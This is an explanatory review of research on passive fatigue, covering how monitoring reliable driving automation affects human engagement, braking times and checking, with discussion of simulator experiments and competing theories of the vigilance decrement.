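# Passive Fatigue: How Supervising Reliable Automation Tires People and Weakens Their Checking

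## What passive fatigue is

Passive fatigue is a tired, disengaged state that psychologists attribute to long periods of monitoring with little or nothing to do. The usual example is a highway driver whose car steers itself and holds its own speed. The driver watches the road for half an hour while the car makes no mistakes. Then a van pulls out from the shoulder, the car doesn't detect it, and the driver has a second or two to brake or swerve. According to the passive fatigue hypothesis, this driver will be slower to notice the van than if they had spent the half hour steering. The hypothesis also predicts that tired drivers check the car less, which tires them further. Researchers have studied the question mostly in driving simulators, with some work on drone and train operation. There is much less evidence about people who supervise AI agents.

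The driver in the example may wait a long time for the car to make a mistake. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of how researchers measure attention in automated cars, cites an analysis of one such car on real roads, which found that the car needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is about once every two and a half to four hours, so on most half-hour drives the driver would not need to act.

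### Active and passive fatigue

The psychologists Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock distinguished active from passive fatigue in a 2001 chapter, *Active and passive fatigue states*. They attributed active fatigue to "continuous and prolonged, task-related perceptual-motor adjustment", meaning the constant small corrections a person makes in response to what they see. They attributed passive fatigue to "system monitoring with either rare or even no overt perceptual-motor requirements" (quoted in Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013, *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*).

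The fatigue of ordinary driving is active. *Fatigue States are Multidimensional* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate that a driver on an interstate changes acceleration more than 1,000 times an hour and corrects the steering about as often, or roughly one adjustment every two seconds. Automation removes nearly all of these adjustments, so Desmond and Hancock expected driving fatigue to change from active to passive as cars took over the driving. Passive fatigue does not strictly require automation, since a trucker using cruise control on a straight, empty highway has almost as little to do.

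Carmakers promote automation as a safety feature because it lowers the driver's workload. A lower workload should relieve active fatigue, which is the strain of doing too much, but it could make passive fatigue worse.

Desmond and Hancock wrote in their chapter that passive fatigue develops over "a number of hours", but none of the drives in the studies that McWilliams and Ward tabulate lasted more than an hour. Either passive fatigue develops much sooner than Desmond and Hancock thought, or the experiments covered only its beginning.

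The word "fatigue" is also ambiguous, because researchers use it both for the task that tires people and for the state that results. If researchers define passive fatigue as whatever monitoring does to people, they can't test whether monitoring causes it. They need a measure of the state that doesn't refer to the task. McWilliams and Ward define passive fatigue as the depletion of attentional resources by a low-demand task, which both refers to the task and assumes one of several competing theories of why the state occurs.

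A related term is underload, which is task demand so low that performance suffers. McWilliams and Ward describe it as the left side of an upside-down U, with demand on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. Performance is poor at the far right, where the task overwhelms the person, and at the far left, where it hardly occupies them. This model is easy to understand but hard to test, because it does not specify in advance where on the curve a given task lies. To establish underload, researchers must show both that demand was low and that performance dropped.

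### Mackworth and the study of watching

Desmond and Hancock called passive fatigue "closely allied with vigilance", and research on vigilance is more than half a century older than their chapter. Vigilance, or sustained attention, is the ability to stay alert for signals over a long period. Researchers began studying it systematically during the Second World War with British airborne radar observers, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched their scopes for blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume, the observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched.

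The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory. In his Clock Test, people watched a hand step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional step that was longer than the rest. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Later experimenters found the same pattern in many other tasks. Researchers call this decline over time in detecting rare signals during continuous watching the vigilance decrement. At least half of the eventual loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

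Vigilance researchers found that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when signals are rarer. For someone supervising a machine, the signals are its errors, so this suggests that a more reliable machine should make each remaining error harder to catch. But people's performance declines less when signals are strong and last longer. Mackworth found a decline when people watched for barely noticeable jumps of a clock hand, and the same decline may not occur when they watch for something as obvious as a van pulling out ahead.

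A drop in detections is also ambiguous. The watcher may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or only less willing to report them. Signal detection theory measures the first with a sensitivity index (d′) and the second with a response criterion (β). In many vigilance experiments, sensitivity held steady while the criterion rose, so false alarms fell along with correct detections. The National Research Council chapter suggests a reason unrelated to tiredness, which is that people learn during the session how rare the signals are and adjust. Sensitivity seems to fall clearly only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

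### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied the vigilance findings to how engineers design work. She argued that automation replaces work people can do with work they do badly. She was writing about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but they cannot automate everything. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, and a large part of these is watching the automatic system in case it goes wrong. Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

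The obvious fixes have their own problems. An alarm can monitor the process, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A supervisor can require operators to log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also can't properly check a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than a person. At most, they can judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The skills they would need in an emergency also fade from lack of use. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

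Bainbridge's paper is an argument with examples, and its claim about the half hour goes beyond its evidence. Mackworth's watchers lost only about a tenth of their accuracy in that time. The paper also gives two different reasons why monitoring fails. People cannot sustain attention, and they may also see no need to. Bainbridge expected operators not to watch a system that had worked acceptably for a long period. An operator who looks away for the second reason may not be tired at all.

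### What a driver has to watch

How much monitoring a driver must do depends on the car's level of automation. SAE, an international engineering society, defines the levels in its standard, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). They run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). Most research on passive fatigue concerns the middle of that range.

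At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road continuously. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor" in its one-page *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car also watches the road, and the driver must take over when it asks. Product names can obscure this difference. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that Tesla added "Supervised" to the name of its Full Self-Driving feature after regulators and car experts complained that the old name misled people, since drivers must keep their eyes on the road at all times.

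The van in the opening example is a Level 2 problem because there is no warning and only the driver's own watching can catch it. A Level 3 driver has no duty to watch the road, so Desmond and Hancock's definition fits that driver less well, although someone who has sat idle for an hour may still be in poor condition when the system asks them to take over. Studies do not always separate the two levels. McWilliams and Ward, for instance, group Levels 1 to 3 together as "partially automated driving".

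SAE assigns a level based on the role the design expects of the driver, regardless of what the driver does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level therefore doesn't show how much a person checks the automation, which means looking at what it is doing and comparing that with what it should be doing. Researchers have to measure checking separately.

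### Two questionnaires

Researchers measure passive fatigue mainly with the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ), which people fill in before and after a task. The version that Saxby and colleagues used in 2007 has 96 items on 11 scales. Matthews, one of the questionnaire's developers, gives sample items in the lecture slides *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*. People rate how "vigorous" they feel, whether the content of the task is interesting, and whether their mind is wandering a great deal.

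The scales combine into three broader scores. Task engagement covers energy, interest in the task and concentration. Distress covers tension, unpleasant mood and low confidence, and worry covers self-focus, low self-esteem and intrusive thoughts. Loss of task engagement is the main measure of passive fatigue, while active fatigue should show up more as distress. To compute the scores, researchers weight the scales using figures from a large reference sample and express the result in standard deviations of that sample. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who starts at the average and loses one standard deviation of engagement then scores below about 84 percent of the reference group.

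The other instrument, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), measures the workload of a task that people have just done. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. In the procedure that NASA set out in its manual, people mark each scale on a line with 20 divisions, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person chooses a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and the overall score is

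workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

Suppose a driver, after an automated drive, rates frustration 60, mental demand 30, effort 25, performance 20 (a high rating means poor performance), time pressure 10 and physical demand 5. If the weights, in the same order, are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted score is 545 ÷ 15, or about 36. The plain average of the six ratings is 25. Saxby and colleagues used a plain average in 2013, on scales from 0 to 10, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from a study that followed the manual.

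A low NASA-TLX score shows that a task felt undemanding, but not that anyone was tired. An earlier version of the index had a fatigue scale, which the developers dropped as irrelevant to workload. The NASA-TLX and the DSSQ both depend on people's memory of how they felt, and neither can show when during a drive the feeling changed. McWilliams and Ward add that filling in the DSSQ before a drive may make drivers more aware of their state of mind.

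### Four separate links

Sleepiness, boredom and complacency are related to passive fatigue but have separate meanings. Sleepiness is the urge to sleep, which grows with hours awake and varies with the time of day. Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be occupied but finding nothing engaging in the task. Complacency is checking automation less than its actual failure rate warrants.

The full hypothesis is a chain that bends back on itself:

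1. Automation lowers the supervisor's task engagement.
2. Lower engagement slows the detection of hazards.
3. Fatigue makes people lean on the automation more, or check it less.
4. Less checking lowers engagement again.

Each link needs its own evidence. To show that automation lowers engagement, an experimenter can randomly assign people to an automated or a manual drive and compare their DSSQ scores, as Saxby and colleagues did. To show that low engagement delays detection, the experimenter has to find that engagement predicts the delay among people who had the same automation. Slow braking after an automated drive is not enough alone, because the driver's foot was off the pedal and the driver may have lost track of the traffic.

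Many studies record automation dependence, the share of cases in which a person accepts the machine's recommendation. This doesn't show how much people check, because a person can check every recommendation from a good system and still accept nearly all of them. The hardest link to test is whether less checking in turn lowers engagement, since an experimenter would have to change how much people check and then measure their engagement again. Without that link, the decline would not reinforce itself. Matthews put a question mark after "vicious cycle" in a slide about drivers who chose to switch the automation on.

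## The simulator experiments that separated passive from active fatigue

Experiments on automation and driver fatigue began before Desmond and Hancock named active and passive fatigue in 2001. *Fatigue and Automation-Induced Impairments in Simulated Driving Performance* (Desmond, Hancock and Monette, 1998) used a driving simulator to study how automating the driving task affects performance on a tiring drive. The 2001 chapter suggested a more precise experiment. If the two states differ, a drive full of corrections should affect people differently from a drive with none.

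Saxby and colleagues, at the University of Cincinnati, designed a simulated drive to produce each type of fatigue. They ran two experiments, described them in conference papers in 2007 and 2008, and published the full account in 2013. The papers share the same participants, so they shouldn't be counted as separate replications. The participant counts differ only for the second experiment, which had 180 people in the 2007 paper and 168 in the 2013 paper, two fewer in each group. The 2013 paper doesn't explain the change, but the main results for engagement are almost the same.

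### Study 1: gusts, automation and normal driving

In the first experiment, Saxby and colleagues randomly assigned 108 students, aged about 20 on average, to one of three drives. In the active fatigue drive, simulated gusts of wind pushed the car around, so the students had to keep correcting their steering and speed. In the passive fatigue drive, the car steered itself and held its own speed. In the control drive, the students drove normally with no gusts. Each drive lasted 10, 30 or 50 minutes, which made nine groups of 12 people. All three drives used the same road, with oncoming traffic but never a car in the driver's own lane. The longer drives repeated the same ten minutes of road but changed the scenery, because monotonous surroundings can tire drivers by themselves.

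The students in the automated car only had to watch two red diamonds in the top corners of the screen and press the turn signal if one changed into a downward arrow, which would mean the automation had failed. The automation never failed. The experimenters added this task so that the students would supervise the car at least a little instead of dozing, but they report no scores for it, so it is unclear how closely anyone watched. The task also required only noticing a change in a symbol, whereas a Level 2 driver has to compare what the car is doing with the road ahead.

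The workload ratings came out as intended. They were highest with gusts, lowest with automation, and in between for normal driving.

Task engagement fell in all three groups, but by very different amounts. Saxby and colleagues report the size of the fall as partial eta squared (ηp²), which compares an effect with the unexplained variation among people. For a simple before-and-after comparison,

ηp² = F ÷ (F + error degrees of freedom),

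where F is the test statistic from the analysis of variance. In the automated group F was 93.49 with 33 degrees of freedom, so ηp² was 93.49 ÷ 126.49, or .74. It was .32 for normal driving and .14 for gusts. A value of .74 doesn't mean that people lost 74 percent of their engagement, because the figure depends on how uniformly people changed as well as how far. The same F values imply that the average drop was about 1.6 times the standard deviation of individual changes in the automated group, 0.7 times in the control group and 0.4 times in the gust group.

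Distress, by contrast, rose most with gusts, and the automated and control groups did not differ significantly afterward. A second questionnaire gave similar results for concentration. Saxby and colleagues reported in 2007 that confusion and distractibility rose most after automated driving, rose less after normal driving, and fell slightly after driving in gusts.

Automation and gusts affected people differently, as Desmond and Hancock had predicted, but the results fit less well with the idea that both states are forms of fatigue. Saxby and colleagues had expected gusts to lower engagement too, though less than automation. The gust drivers instead finished more engaged than the control drivers. They also rated the task as more threatening and harder to control, and reported trying harder. On these measures, the gusts caused stress more than fatigue, at least within 50 minutes.

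Disappointment may also explain part of the automated group's loss of engagement. The students began the experiment about 0.3 standard deviations above the reference average in engagement, and Saxby and colleagues suspect that they were looking forward to the simulator. They filled in the first questionnaire before the experimenters assigned them to a drive, and some then found out that they would not be driving. Since task engagement includes interest in the task, disappointment could lower it within minutes, without any fatigue.

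According to the 2007 report, engagement fell steeply over the first 10 minutes of automated driving and more gradually after that. But each person drove only once, so this pattern comes from comparing the averages of three different groups of 12 people. The time course of engagement did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

In the control group, normal driving also lowered engagement if it went on long enough. These drivers' ratings of challenge, meaning how stimulating they found the task, started high but by 50 minutes had fallen to about the level of the automated group, whose ratings were low from the start. In the general discussion of the 2013 paper, Saxby and colleagues write that challenge declined over time only in the passive condition, but their results show that the decline was largely confined to the control group.

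Drivers seem to lose interest on an empty simulated road whether or not the car drives itself, and automation may mainly make this happen sooner. The control group lost interest while its workload ratings were rising, so a falling workload can't be the whole cause.

### Study 2: a van pulls out

The second experiment added a test of performance. The 168 students, in six groups of 28, drove for 10 or 30 minutes in one of the same three conditions. The experimenters made the gusts stronger and more frequent, and added tunnels, beaches and bicycle races to make the scenery more interesting. Immediately after the main drive, they turned off the gusts and the automation, and everyone drove manually for four minutes on a flat, straight road. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of the car.

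The students who had been sitting in the automated car took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, significantly longer than both the control group (1.22 seconds) and the gust group (1.16 seconds).

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 meters per second, so the 0.16-second difference between the automated and control groups comes to 4.4 meters, about the length of a car. The 0.22-second difference between the automated and gust groups comes to 6.1 meters. Suppose a driver from the control group brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and stops just short of a stationary obstacle. A driver who brakes equally hard but starts 4.4 meters later hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 4.4), or about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

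The groups still overlapped a great deal, with the automated and control averages about half a standard deviation apart. If braking times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver from the automated group would brake later than a randomly chosen control driver about 64 percent of the time. The averages leave out 11 people who never braked. If most of them came from the automated group, the averages understate the harm, but the paper does not report which groups they were in.

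The steering results are harder to interpret. The automated group took 1.02 seconds to swerve and the gust group took 0.65 seconds. But the gust drivers had just spent 10 or 30 minutes making quick steering corrections, so they had practiced the response needed to avoid the van. The control group is the fairer comparison, and the automated group did not differ significantly from it.

Most drivers in the experiment hit the van. None of the 28 people in the 30-minute automated group avoided it, though that result is compatible with a true avoidance rate of up to about 10 percent. The proportion of drivers who crashed differed significantly among the three conditions when the two durations were combined, but too few drivers avoided the van for Saxby and colleagues to test the effect of duration on collisions.

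The automated group was slow to brake when the van appeared, but before that it had unexpectedly kept a steadier position in the lane than the gust group. The standard deviation of lane position was 0.75 for the automated group and 0.89 for the gust group (the paper gives no unit). The control group did not differ significantly from either. Saxby and colleagues suggest that a very steady car is not always a sign of an alert driver, since someone who keeps making small adjustments may be readier to react. The gust drivers may also have kept making large corrections out of habit after the wind stopped.

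The questionnaire results were weaker than in Study 1. The table shows where automation and gusts each differed significantly from normal driving.

| Measure | Automation, Study 1 | Gusts, Study 1 | Automation, Study 2 | Gusts, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Lower | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Task engagement | Lower | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
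| Distress | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Challenge | Lower | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Braking time | Not measured | Not measured | Slower | No clear difference |

In Study 2 the automated group was still significantly less engaged than the gust group, but the control group fell between them and did not differ clearly from either. The effect of condition on the change in engagement shrank from a partial eta squared of .23 in Study 1 to .05. One likely reason is that everyone filled in the second questionnaire after four minutes of identical driving, and most of them had just crashed. The lack of a clear difference between the automated and control groups is therefore weak evidence that they were equally engaged when the van appeared. Still, automation clearly slowed braking compared with normal driving, but the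 experiment did not clearly show the loss of engagement that is supposed to explain it.

### Fatigue or the return to manual driving

In Study 2, unlike in the opening example, the automation was already off when the van pulled out, and the students had been driving manually for two and a half minutes. The experiment therefore measured an aftereffect of automated driving, as Saxby and colleagues acknowledge, and fatigue is only one possible cause of it.

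Drivers may simply need time to get used to driving again. The lane-keeping result counts against this as a general explanation, because the automated group was steering steadily before the van appeared. But the students may still have been unused to braking, because the road was flat, straight and clear ahead and they had little reason to brake after taking over.

The automated group also had less practice with the simulator. By the time the van pulled out, they had driven manually for about five and a half minutes, including a three-minute practice drive, while the control group had driven manually for about 15 or 35 minutes.

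If fatigue caused the delay, people should have braked later after 30 minutes of automation than after 10, but Saxby and colleagues report no effect of duration on reaction times. In Study 2, engagement declined more over the longer drives, and the 2007 report suggests that the richer scenery protected drivers at 10 minutes. It is therefore harder to argue that duration had no effect because most of the fatigue sets in during the first 10 minutes, as it seemed to in Study 1.

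*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), from the same line of research, reported a more direct test in which 180 students drove for 45 minutes. For the first 40 minutes, a third drove manually, a third steered while the car controlled its speed, and a third had a car that did both. Some people in each condition also played a trivia game or talked on the phone, which did not affect their braking. Everyone drove manually for the last five minutes, and a van pulled out about two minutes in.

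Both kinds of automation slowed braking and made people more likely not to brake at all. Three of the 60 manual drivers never braked, compared with 10 of the 60 who had only steered and 13 of the 60 who had neither steered nor controlled their speed. The difference in collisions did not recur. About two thirds of the students hit the van, with similar rates in every condition.

Automation made no significant difference to tiredness, which rose by 1.13 standard deviations over the drive across all the students. It also did not affect confusion or the wish to take things easy. Of the four reported measures of fatigue, it affected only muscle soreness, which was lower in students with full automation. The researchers also gave the DSSQ but left its results out of the paper, so the groups may still have differed in task engagement.

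The researchers nevertheless attribute the slow braking to fatigue. They argue that drivers usually need only two to five seconds to return safely to manual driving, and the van came two minutes later. This is a reasonable argument against a brief disruption at handover, but it doesn't rule out a longer loss of readiness to use the brake. The group that only steered makes that explanation more plausible. These students had been steering for 40 minutes, so they were hardly passive, but they braked late too. Like the fully automated group, they hadn't used the pedals.

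The experiment also tested whether a driver's state predicts braking, as the passive fatigue hypothesis requires. Automation had slowed braking, but tiredness did not predict braking time. Students who reported more confusion braked somewhat faster, even after the researchers controlled for automation and for the game and phone conditions. Tired drivers did wander more in their lane during the earlier part of the drive, so the questionnaire was measuring something relevant to driving.

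The finding that automation slows braking has better support than the explanation that fatigue causes the slowing. Saxby and colleagues cite Young and Stanton, who also found slower braking with automation in 2007, so the effect is not limited to one laboratory. Results on fatigue are more mixed. *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* found that making automation optional did not relieve fatigue, but that is a different question from whether automation causes more fatigue than manual driving.

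### An independent test in Leeds

Kontotasios (2020), working outside the Cincinnati group, tested that question in *Fatigue in pilots who commute by driving*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds on whether a tiring drive to the airport affects people once they are flying. One experiment compared an hour of manual driving with an hour of automated driving, using 60 people who were not pilots. Twenty drove manually, 20 sat in an automated car, and 20 skipped the long drive. Everyone then did 32 minutes of simulated flying tasks, followed by a 14-minute motorway drive.

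Kontotasios made the long drive demanding, with curves, oncoming traffic, cars that pulled out and cars that ran red lights. People in the automated group unknowingly watched a video of a drive through the same simulated environment. They kept their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals because Kontotasios had falsely told them that the car would drift off the road twice and that they would have to correct it. This was closer to Level 2 supervision than watching red diamonds was, since the drivers had to look at the road to notice a drift.

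The automated group found the hour much less demanding and reported less effort, time pressure and frustration, but they got about as tired as the manual group. People rated their fatigue on a seven-point scale, where 2 means "very lively" and 4 means "a little tired". Both groups started at a median of 2 and reached 4 before the hour was over. The ratings were significantly above the starting level from minute 34 in the automated group and minute 44 in the manual group. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall ratings or in how the ratings changed, so the earlier rise is not good evidence that automation tired people sooner.

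A reaction test gave similar results. People pressed a key whenever a ball appeared on a screen, before and after the long drive. Average reaction times rose from 311 to 323 milliseconds in the automated group and from 316 to 340 in the manual group. Both increases were significant, but the difference between them was not.

After the long drive, the automated group did better than the manual group in several ways. Their fatigue ratings fell between the end of the drive and the start of the flying tasks, but the manual group's did not. By the last few minutes of the flying tasks, the automated group reported less fatigue than the manual group, and they did so again on the motorway. They also held a steadier speed at the end of the motorway drive. But during the blocks of the flying tasks when people only had to keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, only the automated group became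 significantly less accurate.

These results fit poorly with the claim that automation is more tiring than driving, but they don't refute it. Kontotasios's manual drive was busy, so it was closer to the gust condition in the Cincinnati experiments than to normal driving. Even so, in Cincinnati the automated group finished the drive less engaged than the gust group, while in Leeds the automated group was never significantly more tired than the manual group. The measures may explain some of this difference. Kontotasios asked people how tired they were instead of using the DSSQ, and someone can lose interest in a task without feeling tired.

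The Leeds experiment was also small. Kontotasios chose the number of participants to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the braking delay in Cincinnati was only about 0.5. Participants also rated their fatigue and workload aloud 12 times during the hour, which may have kept the automated group more alert than an uninterrupted drive would have. The motorway drive ended with an emergency stop that could have been compared directly with the van, but Kontotasios had to discard the data because some people braked so hard that the pedals slid across the floor.

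Kontotasios also cites a 2019 simulator study by Vogelpohl and colleagues in which 35 minutes of either manual or highly automated driving was enough to tire people. The simplest reading of these studies is that a long simulated drive tires people with or without automation. Whether automation adds to the fatigue seems to depend on how dull the manual drive is and which questions the researchers ask afterward.

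### How to isolate monitoring

Desmond and Hancock defined passive fatigue in terms of monitoring, but none of these experiments isolated monitoring. When Saxby and colleagues automated the car, they took away the driver's control, but they also lowered the demands of the task and added a signal to watch for. The control drivers had to watch the road too, so both groups were monitoring something. The loss of engagement could come from monitoring, from having little to do, or from not being in control of the car.

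A better experiment would compare drivers who monitor an automated car for errors with passengers who have no duty to watch anything. Both would sit in the same car and see the same road for the same length of time. If monitoring itself is tiring, the drivers should lose more engagement than the passengers. If inactivity is the cause, both should lose about the same amount, or the drivers might lose less because monitoring gives them something to do. A smaller loss among the drivers would be hard to reconcile with the definition of passive fatigue.

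Researchers would have to check that the two groups behaved differently, since a nervous passenger may watch the road closely and a bored driver may not. They could record where people look, or have the car make small errors and count how many each group notices afterward. They would also need a group that drives manually on a road easy enough that they rate their workload as low as the monitoring group does. This would separate the effect of handing over control of the car from the effect of low demand.

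To control for the return to manual driving, the researchers would first have everyone practice with the simulator until their braking times stopped improving. Another group would drive manually for most of the session and sit in the automated car for only the last minute. If those people also braked late when the van pulled out, fatigue from long monitoring could not be the reason. The researchers could also vary how long after the handover the van appeared, because a problem with readjusting should fade over a few minutes of driving. They would have to give the DSSQ before the van appeared, since people who have just crashed may remember the whole drive differently.

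## Why watching tires people: too little demand or too much

Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at watching a machine. Some think that watching for rare events is hard work that gradually uses up the attention it requires. Others think that watching a reliable machine seems so easy that people stop trying. The cause determines whether a supervisor needs less to do or more. It also affects whether "passive fatigue" is a good name, since a driver worn out from searching the road for hazards has been passive only in not touching the controls.

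Desmond and Hancock defined passive fatigue by how rarely people act. This is a poor measure of how hard they are concentrating, because a task can require almost no action but a lot of attention.

### Running out of attention

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that resource depletion causes the vigilance decrement. Psychologists had usually regarded monitoring as undemanding and attributed the decrement to a fall in arousal, meaning that watchers become less alert when they have too little stimulation. Warm and colleagues reviewed research on types of task, reported workload, brain activity and stress, and concluded that this view was wrong.

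According to resource depletion theory, watching tires people because they have to decide whether each of a steady stream of events is a hazard, and every decision uses some of a limited supply of attention. They can't safely pause, so the supply runs down faster than it recovers. Eventually they have too little left to tell hazards reliably from harmless events, and they miss some hazards despite trying hard.

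Helton and Russell (2015) specify that the theory concerns particular resources for executive processing, not a general store of willpower. Grier and colleagues (2003) argue that the high workload people report in vigilance tasks fits a decline in these resources better than a decline in arousal.

The theory's main weakness is that nobody observes the supply of cognitive resources directly. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the competing theories, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often treat "cognitive resources" as a fairly abstract concept. If worse performance is the only sign of depletion, then depletion doesn't explain why performance got worse. Supporters therefore need independent evidence, such as high ratings of workload and distress, or steeper declines in harder tasks.

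### Trying less hard

Effort regulation is how a person adjusts the effort they put into a task. Peter Hancock and Joel Warm built a theory of stress around it in 1989. Szalma and Teo (2012), who tested the theory, explain that it covers both the demands of a person's surroundings and how the person responds. People normally adapt their effort to the demands, but this can fail when the demands are too high or too low. Warm was later the lead author of the 2008 paper on depletion, so the two theories don't come from entirely separate groups of researchers.

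The psychologist Robert Hockey described the adjustment in more detail in his compensatory control model. As Saxby and colleagues summarize it, people have two ways of coping with a long, demanding task over which they have little control. They can keep their performance up by trying harder, which brings strain, unpleasant mood and fatigue, or they can lower their standards and put in less effort, which feels better but may harm their performance.

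Supervising a self-steering car looks easy, so the driver lowers their standard and puts in little effort. As long as nothing goes wrong, the driver gets no sign that the effort is too low. When a van pulls out, the driver has plenty of attention available but isn't using it on the road.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* cites Hockey and others for the idea that the vigilance decrement comes partly from "degrading goal maintenance". Someone steering a car gets constant reminders of the goal, because the car drifts whenever they neglect it. Someone supervising a car that steers itself may get no reminder for an hour, and the goal of watching can fade without their noticing or deciding to slack off.

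Hemmerich and colleagues discuss opportunity cost as one explanation for why people withdraw effort when they have it to spare. People weigh, often unconsciously, the benefit of continuing a task against the other things they could be doing or thinking about. A driver who has watched an uneventful road for half an hour has learned that watching brings little reward.

### Shrinking capacity and wandering thoughts

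Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that low demand reduces attentional capacity. In their theory of malleable attentional resources, a person's capacity temporarily shrinks or grows to fit the task. When automation makes driving easier, the driver's capacity shrinks. If a hazard then suddenly demands more than the driver has, the driver can't respond normally just by deciding to, unlike a driver who has merely stopped trying.

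Young and Stanton tested the idea in simulated drives of about 10 minutes, during which people also did a visual side task. Their measure, as Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) explain in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, compared the number of correct answers with the time spent looking at the side task. As automation increased, people looked at the task for longer per correct answer, which Young and Stanton interpreted as less efficient attention. But people in an automated car also had more time to spare, so they may have had no reason to look back at the road quickly.

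Other theories hold that the watcher gets bored and their mind wanders from the task to unrelated thoughts. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek developed this idea into the resource-control account. They assume that a person's resources stay constant and that the mind wanders by default, so keeping attention on a task takes executive control. As that control weakens over time, more of the person's resources go to wandering thoughts, until too little is left for the task.

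Hemmerich and colleagues report some early support for this account but say that researchers have not tested it extensively. They also find its explanation of why control weakens rather abstract. Thomson and colleagues say control weakens because people adopt less effortful strategies as they adjust to how rare the targets are. This is close to effort regulation, so the account may differ from it mainly in specifying where the attention goes.

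### What a harder task should do

Making the task harder should show whether tired drivers perform worse because their attention is depleted or because they withdraw effort. Suppose a rested driver has 100 units of attention, a straight road requires 40 and a winding road requires 70. If an hour of driving depletes the driver's attention to 60 units, that is enough for the straight road but not for the winding one, so fatigue should impair driving on the winding road.

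Now suppose the tired driver still has all 100 units but supplies only as many as the road seems to need. The straight road seems to need 25, because nothing obvious happens when the driver relaxes, so the driver falls 15 units short. On the winding road, any lapse quickly sends the car toward the edge, so the driver notices and supplies the full 70. In this case, fatigue should impair driving on the straight road.

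Added demand should therefore make a tired person's performance worse if resources have run low, and better if effort has been withdrawn. But the test works only if the person notices the added demand and has enough capacity to meet it. It also has to measure a change over time or an effect of fatigue, because a harder task produces more errors from the first minute under any theory. The useful quantity is

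gap = hit rate in the easy task − hit rate in the hard task,

where the hit rate is the share of hazards that people detect. If the gap widens during the session, resources are probably running out. If it narrows, people are probably neglecting the easy task.

The other two theories don't fit neatly on either side of this test:

| Theory | What declines | When it should happen | Effect of a harder task on the decline |
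|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | The supply of attention | Gradually, with time on the task | Worse |
| Effort regulation | The effort people choose to supply | Whenever the task starts to seem easy | Better, if people notice that it is harder |
| Malleable resources | Total capacity | Within minutes of a drop in demand | Better if demand stays high, worse if it rises suddenly |
| Resource control | Control over wandering thoughts | Gradually, with time on the task | Could go either way |

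The last entry is uncertain because a harder task may hold people's attention better, but it also suffers more whenever their attention slips.

### Straight roads and wide lanes

Matthews and Desmond (2002), in *Task-induced fatigue states and simulated driving performance*, ran this test in two driving simulator studies. To tire people, they gave them a demanding second task early in the drive. They then removed it and compared their driving with that of a control group who had never done the task. The road had straight and curved sections, so the same drive included easier and harder steering.

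The tired drivers made larger errors in the car's direction and steered less actively, but only on the straight sections. In the second study they also became worse at telling signals from non-signals in a detection task, again only on the straights. Depletion predicts the opposite pattern, with more impairment on the curves than on the straights.

Saxby and colleagues add that the tired drivers made fewer of the small steering movements that keep a car on course, and said they focused less on the task. Matthews and Desmond also found in their second study that a change in motivation altered the effects of fatigue, which is easier to explain if the drivers still had spare attention.

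Matthews and Desmond suggested that fatigue makes people less aware that their performance is slipping, so they don't realize they need to try harder. They did not conclude that the drivers were unwilling to try. Curves would help by making mistakes obvious. If this is right, telling a supervisor to concentrate might do little good, because the supervisor would already believe they were concentrating enough.

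In a master's thesis, *An Investigation Into Control Mechanisms of Driving Performance*, Louw (2013) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure of difficulty. Twenty-four people steered along a narrow, medium or wide lane for 90 minutes. Their control of the car worsened over time, and it worsened most in the wide lane, where steering was easiest. This seems to favor effort regulation, but a wide lane also lets drivers drift further before it matters, and those who sensibly use the extra room will deviate more than those who have to stay in a narrow lane. Louw also concluded that the impairment depended more on time than on demand, which makes the lane comparison less decisive.

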